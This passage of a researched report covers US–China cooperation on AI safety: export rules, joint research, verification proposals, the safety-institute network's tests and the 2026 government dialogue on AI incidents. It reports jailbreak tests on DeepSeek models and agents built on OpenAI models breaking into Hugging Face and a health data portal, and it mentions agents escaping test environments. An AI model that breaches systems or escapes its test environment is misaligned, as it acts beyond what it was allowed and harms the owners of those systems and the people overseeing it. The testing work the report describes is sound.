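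American export rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, so a joint paper on jailbreaks is usually legal. The rules can still cover unpublished technology or advanced chips used in the research. The Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations, includes Huawei. In March 2025 the US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the Beijing session of the dialogues a year earlier. A Huawei employee could help write the Singapore Consensus alongside Microsoft staff, but an American laboratory would need legal advice before running tests with Huawei.

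Institutions often go further than the law requires. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published rules that linked to a broad American sanctions database, implying that they would reject papers from dozens of Chinese organisations and their collaborators. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes what followed. The organisers apologised four days later, blamed a misunderstanding with their legal team, and said they had meant only a list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers. The China Association for Science and Technology still withdrew funding for scientists to attend and stopped counting papers at the 2026 conference as achievements in its assessments.

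According to The Wire China, the China Computer Federation also joined the boycott, but Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference* reports that the federation accepted the organisers' explanation and did not join. Either way, some Chinese scientists decided not to submit papers for fear of seeming politically incorrect at home. Any count based on conference papers would miss the safety researchers among them, even if they published the same work elsewhere.

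Visas and fear of investigation reduce contact at an earlier stage. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading US public university said it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Former students are natural co-authors later in a career, so the effect on joint papers could last for decades.

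Other countries have also cut funding for joint research with China. Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022, according to ASPI. Australia's main grants body cut its funding for projects with collaborators in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. These figures cover all subjects. China's law on foreign non-profits also makes it hard for Western donors to pay for a joint project in Beijing.

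ASPI attributes the decline in collaboration at least partly to such policies. The timing fits, but policy is unlikely to be the only cause, because the pandemic also stopped most travel from 2020 and Chinese researchers have far more potential partners at home than ten years ago. Lifting the restrictions would not necessarily restore the ties of 2019, especially since Chinese people who talked to the Asia Society in July 2026 doubted that the United States would honour any agreement on AI.

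### What rivals can safely share

Some experts think AI is the wrong subject for joint American–Chinese research. A commentary publicised by UC San Diego recommends that the two countries' scientists concentrate on "safe zones" such as polar science and cosmology, which would provoke less political opposition than work on machine intelligence. The Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that the United States gains from scientific contact with China and should limit the security risks rather than end the contact. Neither position establishes which parts of AI research the two countries could safely do together, and cooperation in fields such as polar science would not show whether a language model deceives its testers.

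Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of cooperation between rivals depends on the kind of safety research. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable areas.

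Alignment research is harder to share safely because it often makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. A better method for controlling agents would probably also help turn them into successful products. Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities can instead help attackers. A good set of questions about biological weapons can show them which steps matter, and a list of successful jailbreaks shows them how to attack the model on which those jailbreaks worked.

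Researchers can design verification so that it reveals less. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size and want to check each other's data centres. Under a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model they were training, without disclosing the model. Inspectors would later choose some of the chips, ask the owner for records of the training that produced those fingerprints, and rerun parts of it to check the records. The rerun uses the model itself, so it would have to take place on computers that both sides trust.

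Researchers who look for ways to cheat such a system may learn how to break into the other side's chips. This risk is hard to avoid, because a verification method that nobody has tried to defeat provides little assurance. Scientists could reduce the risk by developing the method on ordinary commercial chips and open-weight models, which both sides already have, and leaving each government to test its own secret hardware.

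Bucknall and his co-authors cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty limit of 150 kilotons, and neither side had to explain how its bombs worked. The precedent applies only partly to AI, because instruments can measure an explosion's yield but nobody has a similar measure of how dangerous a model is. The experiment also had the backing of both governments, which independent scientists can't supply.

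Shared evaluation standards would require less trust than inspections. Two laboratories could agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to report failures, without exchanging any models or secrets. Concordia AI reported in 2026 that Zhou Bowen had suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. One objection is that a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. Laboratories could address this as school examiners do, by publishing the syllabus but keeping the questions secret. A second objection is that Chinese standards also cover political content, which Western scientists would not want to endorse. A joint standard could leave that out and cover only risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

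In the Asia Society's report, Alvin Wang Graylin considers a more general objection, that China would give up little under arrangements of this kind while the United States could lose a good deal. He agrees with the sceptics about China's motives but disagrees about the consequences. He thinks jointly recognised tests are worth having if they let each side check more than it can now, whatever the other side's reasons for joining. This argument is persuasive for tests but less so for his other proposal, to remove some Chinese firms from American restriction lists, because those firms would gain technology as well as goodwill.

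The Singapore Consensus goes further than Bucknall and his co-authors. It claims that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits everyone at "little to no competitive cost". But it also describes doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. If that is right, a Chinese company that learned from American researchers how to make its agents dependable would have a better product to sell, as would an American company that learned from Chinese researchers. Sharing that knowledge could still be worthwhile even though it would help competitors, because an unreliable agent can do damage in any country.

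Safety researchers in the United States and China routinely post papers and code that anyone can use, so stopping them from writing a paper together keeps few secrets from either side. Joint work does pass on practical skill that papers leave out, such as knowing which results to distrust. In a test for loss of control, that skill may matter more than the test questions. American and Chinese teams could exchange it at low risk by testing the same open-weight model separately, publishing their results, and then meeting to work out why the results differ.

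## Cooperation between governments and safety institutes

Governments cooperate on AI safety in two largely separate groups. A network of government safety institutes, mostly from the United States and its allies, has run three joint tests of AI models, but China isn't a member. China's main official channel is a dialogue with the United States, which the two presidents agreed to start in May 2026. Neither government has announced a joint test, a shared dataset or an exchange of staff as a result.

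### Declarations since Bletchley

China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held in England, along with 26 other countries and the EU. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They took on no obligations, but a scientific review commissioned at the summit became the *International AI Safety Report*.

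The signatories divided at later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, which dealt much less with catastrophic risk, while the United States and Britain refused. China and the United States cooperated more at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, but neither these resolutions nor the summit statements required anyone to do research.

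### The network of safety institutes

Ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to link their safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China had no designated institute at the time and had not signed the Seoul agreement.

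Several members have since moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute also dropped the word from its name that year. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits their joint work, which is mainly working out how to test models.

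In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied document. None of these subjects is especially dangerous. The teams wanted to learn how to run a common test, because small differences in prompts or settings can lead two laboratories to get different scores from the same model.

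Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in early 2025. Participants from nine members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another language model judged each answer, and people reviewed the answers too. The safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automatic judge was less reliable in some cases than in others, so a team that relied on it alone could have concluded that a model was safe when the judge had missed harmful answers.

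Spread evenly, 6,000 prompts would give about 120 for each type of harm in each language. If a model failed on 10 per cent of those, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Using the same prompts in every language makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but the exercise could still miss modest differences between, say, Malay and Korean.

The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cyberattacks. The participants said they cared more about methodological problems than about the models' scores. That was sensible for a new kind of test, but it makes the results little help in judging how dangerous any particular model is.

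The United States, which has the most leading AI companies, is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. None of the three exercises tested whether a model would resist human control. They mainly helped by bringing together people who speak the relevant languages and getting them to agree on procedures. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which required the companies' consent. The network as a whole has not done this.

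### Tests without the other side's help

Governments can test open-weight models without an agreement. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the study. The US commerce secretary presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The results could still have been useful to Chinese engineers, but the announcement gave Chinese officials little reason to treat the institute as a partner.

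Concordia AI's monitoring platform includes American models as well as Chinese ones, so each country already has people testing the other's models. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### China's own channels

CnAISDA can send well-known scientists to meetings abroad, but for a joint test it would need engineers and money from its members. Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT would probably do the work. CnAISDA would also find it difficult to join the network without American consent.

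In July 2025 the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan calls for systems to test AI for risks, for countries to share information about threats, and for a widely recognised safety framework. These goals are close to the network's aims, though the China Media Project warns that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones.

At the same conference China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping and a vice foreign minister promoted it again later that year, though Concordia AI found that details remained sparse. It was then still a proposal with no published list of members, and it is unclear who has joined since. China also says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI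 dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The new organisation could support the UN or compete with it, depending on what governments ask it to do.

Zhou Bowen has suggested that countries recognise each other's AI test results, as they already do for some traded goods. A manufacturer can sometimes test a product once, at a laboratory that both countries accept, instead of repeating the test for each market. This would be harder for AI, because the two sides would have to agree on the test, check each other's laboratories, and decide when an updated model needs testing again. The network's members are still working on agreeing on tests, even though most are allies. In 2023 Singapore and the United States compared their guidance on AI risk and published a table showing which parts correspond. The table saves companies some paperwork, but it doesn't oblige either government to accept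 the other's test results.

### From Geneva to the 2026 dialogue

Biden administration officials had to press China to discuss AI. An insider's account in ChinaTalk describes China as unreceptive at first, partly because of American export controls. China became willing to talk when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it would give up little by talking.

The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting achieved little. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

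Direct talks on AI safety then stopped until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement to start a dialogue promises to end a two-year freeze. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he wanted a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang says the summit achieved almost nothing on science and technology.

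The first round took place in September, during a meeting about trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Beforehand, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested to AFP that keeping disputes over chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Instead, the same two officials now deal with tariffs, export controls and AI safety. They have the authority to settle disputes, which the Geneva delegations lacked, but a dispute over chips can now delay discussion of how to test models.

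Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same month. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but Chinese statements kept the old term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an agreement on "SI incidents" would need to make clear that it also covers the agents companies use today.

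### What an incident channel would need

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. If agents from an American company breached a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack.

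In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that before the United States and China can share reports of AI incidents, each government needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious ones. He says the two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and that they need technical staff to handle the reports, perhaps at existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

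China already makes companies report some incidents to the authorities. The nearest US equivalent is a 2025 California law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law may help explain why Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first while Washington moved more slowly (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

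The hardest part is deciding which incidents governments should report. Reporting every successful jailbreak would overwhelm staff with trivial cases, but if governments reported only disasters, the channel might go unused for years and nobody would know whether it worked. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to start with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That would exclude near misses, in which an agent escapes its test environment but does no damage, even though these are probably more common and more useful to researchers.

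Yuyuan Tantian also argues that without notifications there would be no record of cases to show how the risks are changing. A working channel could therefore produce the first body of safety data shared by the two governments. But scientists outside government might never see the data. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which gives officials a reason to keep the reports secret.

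### The exchange due in November

Chinese sources told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had little time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian listed three likely subjects: how to classify risks, how to report incidents, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. Bessent expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would be closer to the network's work than anything the two countries had officially discussed before.

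Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and "taking part" could mean approving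 each strike or approving a whole operation once.

United Daily News reported that the officials' own dialogue was set for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No report that the meeting took place seems to have appeared by 4 December. The governments may have postponed it or held it quietly, as they did with the first round in September, which the commerce ministry disclosed only afterwards.

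The Shenzhen meeting came shortly after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips and Beijing threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue is now part of the trade talks, so it could suffer if the truce breaks down.

### Export controls and access to models

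China also restricts exports of AI. From June 2026 the commerce ministry led private discussions with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not decided anything when it was written. China introduced new controls in October, and at the end of that month Concordia AI concluded that they were "not the end of open weight".

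If that is right, most safety researchers abroad will notice little change at first. They can keep using the models they have already downloaded, and new releases should continue. But if a developer needed a licence to publish one of its strongest models, testers in Montreal or Singapore might get it months late. If the model never left China, they could not examine its internal workings at all, and the American institute could not evaluate it the way it evaluated DeepSeek.

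Export rules can affect joint projects too. China's general rules on technology exports cover transfers through technical cooperation as well as sales, so a laboratory that shares unpublished training methods with a foreign partner may need permission. Cautious universities may avoid such projects even when the law allows them, as some American institutions do. The latest American restrictions apply to Chinese organisations that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. A Chinese team could lose computing power it uses to test agents, even though the rules are meant to limit its ability to build them.

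### Whether talks lead to technical work

Supporters of official talks don't expect quick results. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should aim for a common understanding of AI's risks and opportunities, on which later agreements could build. Earlier summits provide some support for this view. The network ran its first joint test only six months after the statement in Seoul, and Bletchley led to the international scientific report.

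Sceptics can point to relations between the United States and China since the two signed the same declaration. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or stopped over unrelated disputes. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire says Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and he would combine a narrow dialogue with the strongest possible pressure through export controls. He later told a panel, though, that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

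| Channel | Shared tests | Shared data | Staff exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Three exercises | Over 6,000 translated prompts | None known |
| American and British institutes | Two models tested before release in late 2024 | Findings from those tests | Considered in a 2024 agreement |
| Canada with Britain and South Korea | Planned | Evaluation methods, planned | Possible with Britain |
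| US–China dialogue | None known; exchange of practices proposed | None known; incident channel agreed | None known |

By these measures, official talks have helped technical work among countries that already had institutes with engineers and permission to cooperate, but not yet between the United States and China. Talks do not seem to have taken the place of joint research there, since the two governments held no official talks on AI safety and ran no joint tests during the freeze from 2024 to 2026.

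The sceptics have a stronger case about pledges. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons and the 2026 one on military AI both gave the leaders something to announce, but neither came with a public procedure for carrying it out. The incident channel could also be announced without one. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that what counts is whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". The two governments could easily publish both details without revealing secrets about either country's models.
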